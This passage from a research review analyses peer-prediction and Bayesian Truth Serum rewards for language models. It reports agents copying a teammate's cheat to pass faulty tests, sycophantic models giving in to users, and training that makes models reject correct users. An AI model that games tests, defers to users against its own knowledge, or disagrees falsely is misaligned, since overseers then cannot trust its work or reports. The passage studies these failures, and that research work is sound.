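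Vaid did not use peer prediction, and the agents did not agree on a plan. They had a strong reason to copy a teammate's cheat, since it showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not. Most of the experiments also started from a cheat the researcher had planted. Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating on the first problem to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings, and no agent cheated on a second problem.

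The results are still strong evidence against assuming that agents are independent when they share a workspace. An overseer can restore some independence by hiding all answers until every model has submitted its own. This is harder when agents work on one project and need to read one another's code. Hiding answers also doesn't remove the habits that models acquire from shared training.

### Peer scores that leave the weights alone

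*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses peer scores to adjust models' answers without retraining the models. A generator proposes an answer, and three other models, called discriminators, judge whether it is correct. Each discriminator's reward comes from Kong's determinant score, calculated against the other two over a batch of eight questions. After each round, the program adjusts the probabilities of each discriminator's judgements to raise its reward. After ten rounds, the discriminators decide by majority vote whether the answer is correct. The models' weights never change, so the adjustments don't carry over to the next batch.

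The table shows accuracy on four tests. ARC covers school science, MMLU many academic subjects, and GPQA graduate-level science.

| Test | Best discriminator alone, before | Vote before | Vote using the best rival method | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 84.2% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 70.7% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 50.8% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 9.2% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

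On MMLU, the final vote was eight points more accurate than the best discriminator had been alone, so the models did more than copy the strongest one. Their individual accuracies also converged, from 42%, 46% and 63% at the start to between 68% and 69% at the end. On GPQA, where each question has four options, even the final result was below the 25% expected from guessing.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the score's incentive for honesty, but their procedure can also reward a discriminator for changing a correct judgement to match another discriminator's. Suppose one discriminator judges four answers as right, right, wrong, wrong, while another judges them as right, wrong, wrong, wrong. Both judge one answer right and two wrong, and only the first judges the remaining answer right. The determinant is therefore 1 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 2. If the second discriminator changes its judgement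 of that answer to match the first, the determinant rises to 2 × 2 = 4, whether or not the original judgement was correct.

Kong's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that a respondent applies the same rule to every question, using only her own evidence. The adjustments in this procedure depend on the peers' answers to each question, so they pass information between the discriminators. That can raise accuracy when the discriminators have different information, as they seem to here. But the comparison methods did not let the discriminators influence one another, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the determinant score from the benefit of sharing answers.

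The proof also assumes that the discriminators' mistakes are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds because the models process the questions separately, but models can process questions separately and still make the same mistakes. One of the three discriminators was the same Qwen model as the generator, and another was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained.

### Training towards a joint answer

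Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, do change the weights. Three small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters each, answer a mathematics problem in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the group's joint answer, and the models change places between rounds of training so that each has a chance to give it. If *x* is the problem, *y* a model's answer and *z* the joint answer, the score is

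*r* = ln P(*z* | *x*, *y*) − ln P(*z* | *x*).

This score has the same form as the payment in peer prediction, but each model supplies its own probabilities, so no separate expert is needed. The score is used in an unusual way. Each model trains on its own answer with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(*r*/3)), so a higher score gives a lower weight. An answer that predicts the joint answer well (*r* = 3) gets a weight of 0.27, while one that points away from it (*r* = −3) gets 0.73. The model that gives the joint answer simply trains on that answer.

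Feng and colleagues describe the larger weight as a stronger correction for models that disagree with the group. But training a model on its own answer normally makes that answer more likely, so the formula seems to reinforce disagreement rather than correct it. They do not test the same sequence of models without the weights, so it is unclear how much the weights contribute.

The procedure raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points on 500 problems from MATH, 3.0 on simultaneous equations and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. Gains for individual models ranged from 0.9 to 7.7 points. Training each model only on answers it produced alone gave lower accuracy in all nine cases, although some differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. On the word problems, Gemma reached 57.5% with the group and 57.3% alone, while Qwen reached 90.2% with the group and 83.2% alone.

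The models were tested on the same problems they had trained on, though they had not seen the correct answers. Feng and colleagues leave tests on new problems to future work. Two of the comparison methods were trained on different problems, which makes those comparisons less informative. The paper's theory also overestimates the gains. Its equations imply that a group with any initial ability will eventually reach perfect accuracy, but in the experiments the gains had largely levelled off after five passes through the problems.

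### Which scheme pays for what the group lacked?

None of the three rewards a model for something it alone knows, which is a general limit of peer prediction. In the vault example, suppose only one model reports the theft. Under Chen and colleagues' procedure, the model can raise its reward by moving its judgement on that question towards the others'. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, its report would get a large training weight if it pointed away from the joint answer, but a false alarm could get an equally large one, because the larger weight depends only on disagreement.

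Qiu and colleagues' score comes closest to rewarding new information, because it can give a model credit for reporting what only a minority of the group knows. Their recovery experiment didn't test this, because the participants were copies of one model and differed mainly in whether they were told to deceive.

In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues propose making the group large and varied, so that a model can never be sure it is the only one that knows something. They suggest the same remedy for collusion, but call these measures "more like heuristics than robust solutions". Another suggestion is to include people among the respondents. If one of them had inspected the vault and reported the theft, a model that also reported it would help the expert predict that person's answer, and could earn a reward for doing so.

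## Training a language model on the Bayesian Truth Serum to resist user pressure

A sycophantic model often has information that it does not report. It answers a question correctly when asked directly, then gives the wrong answer once a user has endorsed it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that training on human feedback can encourage this by favouring answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones. In August 2026, Mytsyk and colleagues tried to reverse this by using the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) to compute rewards without the correct answers.

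### A crowd made of one model

The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Mytsyk and colleagues drafted 1,000 true/false questions with ChatGPT and checked them by hand. The questions cover subjects such as arithmetic, health, world capitals and common myths, and each includes a user's opinion. In one, a user from Erdenet claims that Erdenet is the capital of Mongolia, and the model has to answer whether Ulaanbaatar is. They used 800 questions for training, 100 for choosing among saved versions of the model, and 100 for the final test.

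For each training question, the model writes 64 separate answers to the same prompt, which includes the user's statement. Each answer contains reasoning, a verdict of true or false, and a prediction report. These 64 answers from one model make up the entire crowd, and the program uses their verdicts and predictions to compute a BTS score for each answer. GRPO uses these scores as rewards.

Suppose 48 of the 64 answers are "true", each paired with a prediction that 80% of answers will be "true". The other 16 follow the user and are "false", each paired with a prediction of 50% "true".

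| Verdict | Information score | Prediction score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | +0.053 | −0.007 | +0.046 |
| False | −0.006 | −0.131 | −0.137 |

Training on this group makes "true" more likely. The group's rewards add up to zero, so they stay the same when GRPO subtracts the group average.

Mytsyk and colleagues want the model to report what it believes, whether or not that belief is correct. They treat the verdict each reasoning attempt reaches as a private signal about what the model believes. Repeated samples from one model work poorly as a crowd for finding the truth, but they have an advantage for this more modest aim because they automatically start from a common prior.

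The prediction reports fit the theory less well. The model is asked to predict what percentage of "people on Earth" would answer "true", but its prediction is scored against the 64 samples. If 95% of people would say "true" and only 60% of the samples do, a model that correctly predicts 95% still loses reward. Mytsyk and colleagues used the human percentage as a stand-in for the samples' percentage and did not check how closely the two match.

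### What the theorems prove

The first of three theorems shows that, whatever verdict an answer gives, its best prediction is the one the model actually believes. When the two parts of the score have equal weight, this holds for a group of any size. A model could therefore increase its reward by misreporting only if it distorted its verdicts.

By the second theorem, an honest verdict earns more on average than one that follows the user, if the group is large enough. This is true when all the other answers are honest, and also when any fraction of the group follows the user, provided the predictions account for this.

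The third theorem shows that if all 64 answers follow a common rule, their information score cannot be higher than it would be if they were honest. If every answer is the same, the information score is zero.

The second theorem holds on average over many questions, but on a single question, always agreeing with the user can earn more than honesty. In one of the paper's examples, predictions are close to 50% whatever the verdict. If 90% of the model's honest answers would agree with the user anyway, always agreeing earns 0.59 and honesty earns 0.37. If only 10% would agree, always agreeing earns −1.61 and honesty still earns 0.37. Mytsyk and colleagues note that rewarding agreement in the first case does little harm, because the model already believes what the user said. But the average favours honesty only if the training data contains enough questions on which the model's honest answers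 would mostly disagree with the user.

The theorems rank fixed patterns of behaviour by the reward they earn. They do not show that training will make a model less sycophantic, and Mytsyk and colleagues state that they have not proved that GRPO moves a model towards the pattern with the higher reward. The theorems also do not concern correctness, since BTS rewards sincere beliefs whether they are true or false.

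As in peer prediction, a group that reversed every verdict would earn as much as an honest one, though Mytsyk and colleagues expect a model that starts out mostly honest to stay that way. The model learns nothing when all 64 answers in a group give the same verdict and predict it with certainty, because they all earn zero and GRPO learns only from differences in reward.

### Results for the main model

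Mytsyk and colleagues asked each test question twice, with and without the user's statement, and counted how often the verdict changed. They ran this test with both the training prompt, which calls for a verdict and a prediction, and a simpler prompt that calls for only a verdict.

| Prompt | Verdicts changed by the user's statement | Accuracy with the statement | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
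| Verdict only | 23% before, 4% after | 80% before, 93% after | 97% before, 95% after |
| Verdict and prediction | 26% before, 7% after | 73% before, 93% after | 92% before, 92% after |

With the simpler prompt, the user's statements had lowered the model's accuracy by 17 points, and training recovered 13 of them. The model could already give most of these answers without those statements, so this is a clear case of a reward bringing out knowledge that a model was not reporting. The improvement also carried over to a prompt the model had not trained on.

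The test had only 100 questions, so the true final rate of changed verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, though the fall from 23% is far too large to be due to chance. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, so nobody knows how much the result would vary between runs.

The untrained model may have made some of its errors because it judged the user's statement instead of the question, not because it deferred to the user. In one published example, the question is whether pregnant women should take the usual prenatal vitamins, and the user says that the vitamins cause birth defects. The model reasons that the user's statement is false and that doctors recommend the vitamins, then answers "false". In a group of answers about Mongolia, the model repeatedly concludes that Ulaanbaatar is the capital and that the user is mistaken, and again answers "false".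 Mytsyk and colleagues treat such cases as sycophancy, but training that fixed this confusion would improve the scores without making the model more willing to contradict someone.

Counting changed verdicts also treats every change as a fault. A user who says that she lives in Yangon and that it is the capital of Myanmar is wrong about the capital, but her claim is still some evidence because she lives there. *BASIL* (2025) proposes measures that separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to what the user has said, which would suit such cases better.

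### Four other models

The same training had much less effect on three of the four other models. The table shows results with the simpler prompt, except in the third column.

| Model | Verdicts changed | Verdicts changed, training prompt | Accuracy with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 23% to 4% | 26% to 7% | 80% to 93% |
| Phi-3-mini | 22% to 13% | 26% to 14% | 75% to 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33% to 33% | 34% to 25% | 63% to 78% |
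| Qwen3-4B | 10% to 12% | 10% to 7% | 90% to 91% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% to 19% | 20% to 19% | 84% to 86% |

All five models have 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models that most people use. Qwen had little room to improve, but Llama and Gemma had plenty.

These figures describe the best version of each model, chosen from several saved during training. Gemma got worse as training continued. On the 100 questions used to choose the version, the share of changed verdicts rose from 23% early in training to 32% at the end, and accuracy with the user's statement fell from 73% to 60%.

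Phi-3's training went wrong in another way. Partway through, the model gave good answers with and without the user's statement. Later it gave the same verdict to every question, so the share of changed verdicts fell to zero and accuracy fell to 49%. The automatic rule selects the version with the fewest changed verdicts, so it picked one of these later versions. Mytsyk and colleagues instead used the correct answers to choose the earlier version by hand, which means the method did need correct answers for this model.

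They also trained the models on conversations in which a user objects four times in a row. SmolLM3 held its position for an average of 3.56 of the five turns, compared with 2.78 before training. All five models improved, three of them significantly. But a model could do well on two of the three kinds of conversation by never changing its answer. In the third kind, where the user holds a false belief and the correct option varies between conversations, none of the five models held out significantly longer. Some of SmolLM3's gain came from better formatting, since unreadable replies counted as giving in and the number of conversations containing one fell from 50 to 20 out of 200.

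### The price of doing without correct answers

Mytsyk and colleagues compared their method with others that do use correct answers, all applied to SmolLM3 and tested with the simpler prompt.

| Training method | Verdicts changed | Accuracy with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| BTS | 23% to 4% | 80% to 93% |
| GRPO with a reward for correct answers | 23% to 5% | 78% to 95% |
| Examples where the user's opinion has no bearing on the answer | 24% to 1% | 77% to 99% |
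| The same examples, adjusting only the parts of the model most responsible | 24% to 3% | 77% to 96% |
| SMART, which searches for good lines of reasoning | 23% to 17% | 78% to 78% |

BTS did about as well as a direct reward for correctness. The third method in the table did slightly better than both. It took under three minutes to train, compared with about 15 hours for BTS, and used about one eightieth of the computing. The difference arises because GRPO generates 64 answers to every question. A smaller group might work nearly as well, but Mytsyk and colleagues did not try one.

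The fourth method's accuracy fell when the prompt also asked for a prediction, even on questions without a user's statement. BTS improved the model's answers with or without that request.

Correct answers were easy to get in this experiment. BTS would be worth using where they are hard to get, as with most questions an overseer can't check. But the model would also be wrong more often on those questions, and the reward would preserve its errors.

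### Which part of the score did the work?

To find out, Mytsyk and colleagues retrained SmolLM3 with different weights on the two parts of the score.

| Reward | Verdicts changed | Verdicts changed, training prompt | Accuracy with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts equally | 23% to 4% | 26% to 7% | 80% to 93% |
| Double weight on predictions | 23% to 2% | 24% to 2% | 78% to 94% |
| Double weight on information | 23% to 9% | 24% to 6% | 78% to 90% |
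| Prediction score alone | 23% to 9% | 24% to 3% | 78% to 89% |
| Information score alone | 23% to 47% | 24% to 0% | 78% to 49% |

Training on the information score alone badly damaged the model's performance. With the training prompt, the model gave the same verdict to every question, which explains the 0%. With the simpler prompt, it still got 95% of questions right when the prompt contained no user opinion, but only 49% when it did. It seems to have learned to give one fixed verdict whenever a prompt contained a user's opinion. It had not simply become more obedient, because the users were wrong and a model that always followed them would have scored close to zero.

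Mytsyk and colleagues had predicted this kind of problem. Suppose 80% of the answers are honest, but the average prediction is that 90% will be. The honest verdict is then less common than predicted and scores ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12, while following the user scores ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.69. The prediction score normally corrects this by pulling predictions towards the true 80%, where both verdicts score zero. Without it, nothing keeps the predictions accurate, and whichever verdict is spreading faster than predicted keeps scoring higher.

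By the same reasoning, sycophancy should rise at first under the full score, until the predictions improve. It did so in four of the five runs that used BTS scores. With double weight on information, for example, the share of changed verdicts rose from 24% to 31% before falling to 7%. Sycophancy did not rise at first in the run that rewarded correct answers. But there was only one run of each kind, so the pattern could be chance.

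The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because this score does not depend on the verdict. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two guesses. One is that the prompt, which promises the model a reward if its answer is "more common than expected", might discourage agreement with the user even when the reward does not depend on the verdict. But the runs with Robust BTS used the same prompt and did not reduce sycophancy, so the wording can't be enough on its own.

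Their other guess is that majority answers also tend to come with better predictions. In the example with 64 answers, the "true" answers came with a prediction that 80% would be "true", close to the actual 75%, while the "false" answers came with a prediction of 50%. The difference in prediction scores, 0.124, is about twice the difference in information scores, so training on prediction scores alone would still make "true" more likely. If this explanation is right, much of the benefit came from training the model towards its own most common answer. That would help a model like SmolLM3, which was right about 80% of the time under pressure, and harm one that usually gave in.

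### A premium for rare answers, or less noise?

Mytsyk and colleagues also trained SmolLM3 with the Peer Truth Serum, which needs no predictions, and with two forms of Robust BTS. The second form keeps the group's total reward fixed, so coordinating cannot increase it.

| Reward | Verdicts changed | Accuracy with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| BTS | 23% to 4% | 80% to 93% |
| Peer Truth Serum | 22% to 7% | 79% to 93% |
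| Robust BTS | 22% to 33% | 79% to 66% |
| Robust BTS with a fixed total | 22% to 22% | 79% to 74% |

The theory of incentives would suggest the opposite, since Robust BTS has the strongest guarantee of honesty and the Peer Truth Serum the weakest. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from giving extra reward for rare answers. BTS divides an answer's actual share by its predicted share, and the Peer Truth Serum gives a larger reward for matching a peer on an answer that has been rare so far. In their view, Robust BTS rewards matching a peer but gives no extra reward for rare answers.

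Alternatively, they suggest, the noise in Robust BTS's rewards could have been enough on its own to keep the model from learning. BTS compares each answer with the whole group, while Robust BTS uses one other answer's prediction and a third answer's verdict, so its rewards are much noisier.

The formulas give some support to the second explanation. Robust BTS never calculates how common an answer is, but on average it still favours the verdict that is more common than predicted. If a share *x* of the group says "true" and the reference answer predicted *y*, saying "true" earns 4*δ*(*x* − *y*) more on average than saying "false", where *δ* is the smaller of *y* and 1 − *y*. With an actual share of 80% and a prediction of 70%, the advantage is 0.12. But for each "true" answer, the part of the reward that depends on the verdict is either 1 or 0, depending on which verdict the third answer happens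 to give. In the same case, BTS gives "true" an advantage of 0.54 and gives every "true" answer the same information score.

Noise can't fully explain the difference, because the Peer Truth Serum also compares each answer with just one other. But its success casts some doubt on the first explanation too. Its record of past answers starts out even for every question, and the program updates the record only after scoring a group. So the first time a question came up, a match on either verdict earned the same reward, and the model was simply rewarded for agreeing with another sample. The share of changed verdicts was already falling during this first pass through the questions, and it reached 7% a fifth of the way into the second. Rewarding agreement alone seems to have caused some of this drop, as the result for the prediction score also suggests.

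Mytsyk and colleagues present the premium for rare answers only as a conjecture, based on four rewards and one set of questions. They also note that nobody has tried the obvious comparison of rewarding each answer for matching its group's majority and seeing whether sycophancy falls.

### Users who were always wrong

These tests hardly distinguish a model that uses what it knows from one that contradicts the user, since both can score well. According to the appendices, the user's opinion in each true/false question "is written to push against the correct answer", and the user is wrong in all eight published examples that include an opinion. The training questions come from the same set. A version of SmolLM3 that answered normally when the user gave no opinion and contradicted every opinion it was given would have had 100% accuracy under pressure and changed 3% of its verdicts, better than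 the trained model's 93% and 4%.

None of the tests, including the conversations, measure whether a trained model still agrees with a user who is right. In two of the three kinds of conversation, the user is again always wrong. In the third, the user disagrees with whatever the model said first, and the score measures only whether the model keeps its first answer.

The published figures contain one indirect check. When a model gets a question wrong without the user's statement, it already holds the view the user is about to express. If it switches to the correct answer after the user agrees with it, it has moved away from the user's view. Each question has only two possible answers, so the number of these switches can be calculated from the accuracies and the number of changed verdicts. The table shows how many of the errors it made without the user's statement the model reversed in this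 way, with the simpler prompt.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 of 11 | 15 of 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6 of 12 | 9 of 13 |
| Phi-3-mini | unclear, as some answers were unreadable | 6 of 7 |

A model that contradicted every user would reverse all of its errors. After training, SmolLM3 reversed one of five errors, so its improvement does not seem to come from always contradicting users. With the training prompt, however, it reversed four of eight errors.

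Llama's results are more worrying because it changed its verdict as often as before, even though its accuracy under pressure rose by 15 points. It gave in to the user on 18 questions, down from 28, but switched away from a verdict the user shared on 15, up from 4. Its accuracy without any user's statement also fell, from 88% to 80%. Much of its apparent gain therefore came from questions it could not answer correctly by itself, where disagreeing with the user happened to produce the right answer.

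The numbers are small, and there are explanations other than a learned habit of contradicting users. An absurd statement, such as the claim that soda and rest can treat a diabetic emergency, may prompt a model to give the correct answer. A model that judges the user's incorrect statement instead of the question will also say "false" every time, which is right on half the questions. Repeating the same 100 questions with users who give the correct answer would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that had learned to contradict users would then start getting the questions wrong.

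## When a reward for disagreeing produces false disagreement

Mytsyk and colleagues' tests could not rule out that their reward had taught some models simply to disagree with users, and the formula behind the reward doesn't rule it out either.

### When a contrarian answer pays

The BTS information score compares the share of respondents who give an answer with the share they predicted. The Peer Truth Serum compares the share of peers who give an answer with that answer's share in a public tally. The table assumes a rare answer has a 10% share in the predictions (for BTS) or the tally (for the Peer Truth Serum), and sets the Peer Truth Serum's constant to 1.

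| Share who give the rare answer | BTS, rare answer | BTS, common answer | Peer Truth Serum, rare answer | Peer Truth Serum, common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.69 | +0.05 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15% | +0.41 | −0.06 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 20% | +0.69 | −0.12 | 2.00 | 0.89 |

These payments don't depend on which answer is correct. If peers give the rare answer 15% of the time, every respondent earns more on average by giving it too, even one whose own evidence strongly supports the common answer.

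Rarity alone doesn't pay. An answer that fewer people give than the baseline suggests loses under both schemes, so a lone contrarian gains nothing. If *x* is the actual share and *q* the predicted share, the rare answer's advantage under BTS is

ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)] − ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)],

which is positive only when *x* is larger than *q*. Contrarian answers therefore pay when many respondents turn to the same one faster than the predictions allow for. Separate people rarely do this without an agreement, but samples from one model can do it whenever a training update or a phrase in the prompt shifts them all.

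Variation among the predictions can also raise the score for a rare answer, because BTS uses their geometric mean. Suppose half the respondents predict 5% for the rare answer and half predict 20%. The ordinary average is 12.5%, but the geometric mean is 10%. If exactly 12.5% of respondents give the rare answer, it scores +0.22 and the common answer scores almost zero, even though the predictions were right on average. Such variation may reflect real differences in evidence, but in repeated samples from one model it may be noise.

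### Settling, collapsing and cycling

The premium shrinks as predictions catch up, and a simple model shows when they do. The model starts with 20% giving the rare answer and 10% predicted to give it, an advantage of 0.81. Each round of training raises the log odds of giving the rare answer by *a* times the advantage, and the log odds of the prediction by *b* times the advantage, so the next round's advantage is (1 + *a* − *b*) times the last.

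| *a* (answers) | *b* (predictions) | Advantage multiplied by | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Settles with 27% giving the rare answer |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | Collapses, with 98% giving it after five rounds |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | −1 | Cycles, with predictions swinging between 10% and 40% |

Training settles when the predictions adjust somewhat faster than the answers, but it cycles when the predictions overshoot. Even when training settles, the rare answer's share ends at 27% rather than 20%, because the answer kept spreading while the predictions were still adjusting. The final share depends on how fast the predictions and answers adjust, not on which answer is correct.

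Training collapses when it changes the answers faster than the predictions, as happened in the run that used only the information score. Once the predictions catch up, all the rewards are equal, so further training can't undo the collapse.

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which removes the effect of the premium's size. Suppose 20% of answers are contrarian and earn more than the rest. After the division, each contrarian answer gets +2 and each common answer gets −0.5, whether the original difference was 0.81 or 0.001. In general, if a fraction *x* of answers are contrarian, the two values are √((1 − *x*)/*x*) and −√(*x*/(1 − *x*)). A shrinking premium therefore pushes as hard as a large one until it reverses, so the share of contrarian answers overshoots and steps back instead of settling smoothly.

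Differences in the prediction scores reduce this effect by adding to the spread. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a premium of 0.001 gives contrarian answers an advantage below 0.01. The Peer Truth Serum has no prediction scores, so small premiums are more dangerous there, though its random choice of peers also adds some spread.

### Contests that pay only the winner

Economists have studied the same temptation in professional forecasters. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) models two motives together. A forecaster who wants to look well informed may herd, moving her forecast towards what everyone already expects. One who competes for a single prize has the opposite incentive and exaggerates her differences from the others.

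Suppose ten contestants all believe that each event in a contest has a 70% chance of happening, and nine of them report 70% every time. The contestant with the lowest total squared error wins the prize, and ties split it. The table shows how the tenth contestant does.

| Tenth contestant's report | Chance of winning, one question | Chance of winning, ten questions | Added squared error per question |
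|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | 35% | 0.01 |
| 80% | 70% | 38% | 0.01 |
| 90% | 70% | 17% | 0.04 |

The forecaster has no private information, but disagreeing in either direction more than triples her chance of winning the ten-question contest, because an honest forecast would tie her with everyone else. Suppose instead that 100 such forecasters, who all think yes is 70% likely, pick yes or no and share a $100 prize among those who are right. Once 70 say yes and 30 say no, both answers pay $1 on average, so nobody has a reason to switch, even though the 30 who say no expect the answer to be yes.

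In a 2007 paper, Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed forecasters who care about beating one another. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, they concluded that such forecasters rationally report extreme probabilities, and that the more competitive ones exaggerate more. An observer would mistake this exaggeration for overconfidence. According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), forecasters also misreport in real contests. The paper's example of a winner-takes-all prize is the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that gave the top 2% of forecasters the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference.

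Witkowski and colleagues proposed restoring honesty by awarding the prize through a lottery. Each contestant's score is one minus her squared error. Her chance of winning is one tenth, plus a tenth of the difference between her score and the average of the others' scores. Her chance rises in proportion to her score, so an honest report is best again. In the example, reporting 80% lowers her chance from 10% to 9.9%.

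The lottery encourages honesty but leaves much of the result to chance. A contestant who knew the outcome for certain would win a one-question contest only 12% of the time. The organiser can hold a separate lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, which keeps honesty optimal if the events are independent. But even over 300 questions, a contestant who knew every outcome would lose about half the time. *WOMAC* (2025) notes that every earlier proposal for honest contests adds such randomness, even though noisy outcomes already make it hard to identify the best forecaster.

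An AI developer can avoid the problem more easily by rewarding every forecast in proportion to its score instead of holding a contest. Training that keeps only the highest-scoring of several forecasts favours exaggeration in the same way as a single prize.

### Sincere dissent and devil's advocates

An overseer might want a model to disagree because of the effect on people's thinking, whether or not the disagreement is sincere. Groups have long appointed devil's advocates for this reason, and psychologists have compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent.

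Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people discussed how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant read arguments that she believed came from three others, though the experimenters had written them all. Two of the others agreed with her that compensation should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high figure. When the third disagreed, the participant learned either that this was the dissenter's real opinion or that the experimenter had assigned the role. The dissenter's arguments were the same either way. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

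Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report an earlier comparison in which devil's advocates mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. Their own experiment measured the number and quality of solutions people proposed. It compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: those the group knew agreed with the assigned position, those the group knew disagreed with it, and those whose real opinion was unknown. Sincere dissenters did better than all three.

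Since the arguments in the compensation experiment were the same, any difference in people's thinking must have come from what they believed about the speaker. An AI's false dissent might therefore stimulate an overseer's thinking if the overseer believes it is sincere. But overseers who learn that training rewards the model for disagreeing have reason to treat it as a devil's advocate, and may then discount its sincere objections too.

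### Models that reject correct users

Research on reducing sycophancy provides direct evidence of false disagreement in language models. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for it with 1,000 questions that a model had first answered incorrectly. The user then suggested the correct answer and added "I am not sure". The table gives the range of results across three models with about 7 billion parameters, alongside their accuracy when the question contained false information.

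| Method | Accepts the user's correct answer | Accuracy despite false information |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | 61–75% | 4–9% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreeing with wrong users | 27–47% | 20–24% |
| GRPO with a reward for correct answers | 36–50% | 28–37% |
| SMART | 65–80% | 43–50% |

The fine-tuned models rejected most of the correct suggestions. Even a reward for correct answers made models much less willing to accept help than step-by-step prompting did. SMART, the paper's own method, avoided most of this loss. It rewards each step of reasoning for its information gain about the correct answer, so models get no reward just for agreeing or disagreeing. But SMART requires the correct answers, and it improved results much less in a comparison by Mytsyk and colleagues, who had to reconstruct the method.

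A user can also supply evidence instead of an opinion. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to keep their correct answers when a user pushes back without a reason, then measured how often the models corrected wrong answers after reading a note with relevant evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave in to unsupported pressure fell by 33 points, but the rate at which it corrected itself fell by 54 points. When the user presented the evidence as a personal opinion, the correction rate fell by 49 points.

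Across four models and four sets of questions, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but in nine of those 12 the model also became worse at using evidence. On questions about obscure people and works, the same Llama model got better at both resisting pressure and using evidence. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both yielding to pressure and responding to evidence, which may explain why training often shifts both in the same direction.

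Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found an even closer link when adjusting a model's internal activity. When a user asked whether it was sure, Qwen3-4B abandoned 6.1% of its correct answers and corrected 13.8% of its wrong ones. After one adjustment, it abandoned none of its correct answers but corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy did not change, because it had started with about twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so the correct answers it kept offset the corrections it no longer made.

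Whether a challenge helps overall depends on a simple rule. If a model starts with accuracy *A*, abandons a share *k* of its correct answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, a challenge raises accuracy when

*A* < *c*/(*c* + *k*).

With room for a full reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers when challenged and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. At those rates, a challenge raises accuracy if the model's initial accuracy is below 76%. It was 66%, and the challenge raised it by 5.7 points. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and the benefit disappeared. The model also abandoned fewer of its right answers, 8.4%, so a test that counts only abandoned right answers would have rated the short replies as better.

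Instructions can cause similar problems without any training. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight widely used models in long conversations with a simulated user. Under sustained pressure, they either gave in or, when told to prioritise accuracy, overcorrected. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added an instruction against sycophancy to questions where the user held a false belief. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek and Doubao changed 21.8% and 20.9% of their correct answers to expressions of uncertainty. The shift was smaller with reasoning switched on. *SWAY* (2026) found that a plain instruction not to be sycophantic can increase sycophancy.

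Results from these methods show that models can easily learn or adopt a general resistance to users. They don't show how often BTS or the Peer Truth Serum would cause overcorrection, because the methods did not reward rare answers.

### Paying for rarity only after a check

The most direct remedy is to give the extra reward only to answers that pass an independent check. Several research teams did this in 2026 for problems with checkable answers that a model can reach in different ways. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) groups a model's attempts by overall strategy and gives more weight to correct attempts that use a rare one. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, group correct solutions by fixed cues in the text, which requires no second model and lengthens training by only 6%. Their method improved two models' results on AIME problems when each could make repeated attempts,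 and the gains were largest with many attempts.

In these schemes, an unusual wrong answer can earn a premium only if the check passes it by mistake. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and a passing answer earns 1, or 1.5 if it is rare. A contrarian guess that is right 5% of the time passes 14.5% of the time and earns 0.22 on average. A common, honest answer that is right 80% of the time earns more, at 0.82. But on questions where the honest answer is right less than 13% of the time, the guess earns more. Rarity premiums are therefore riskiest on the hardest questions, where an overseer would most like new information.

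### Keeping predictions accurate

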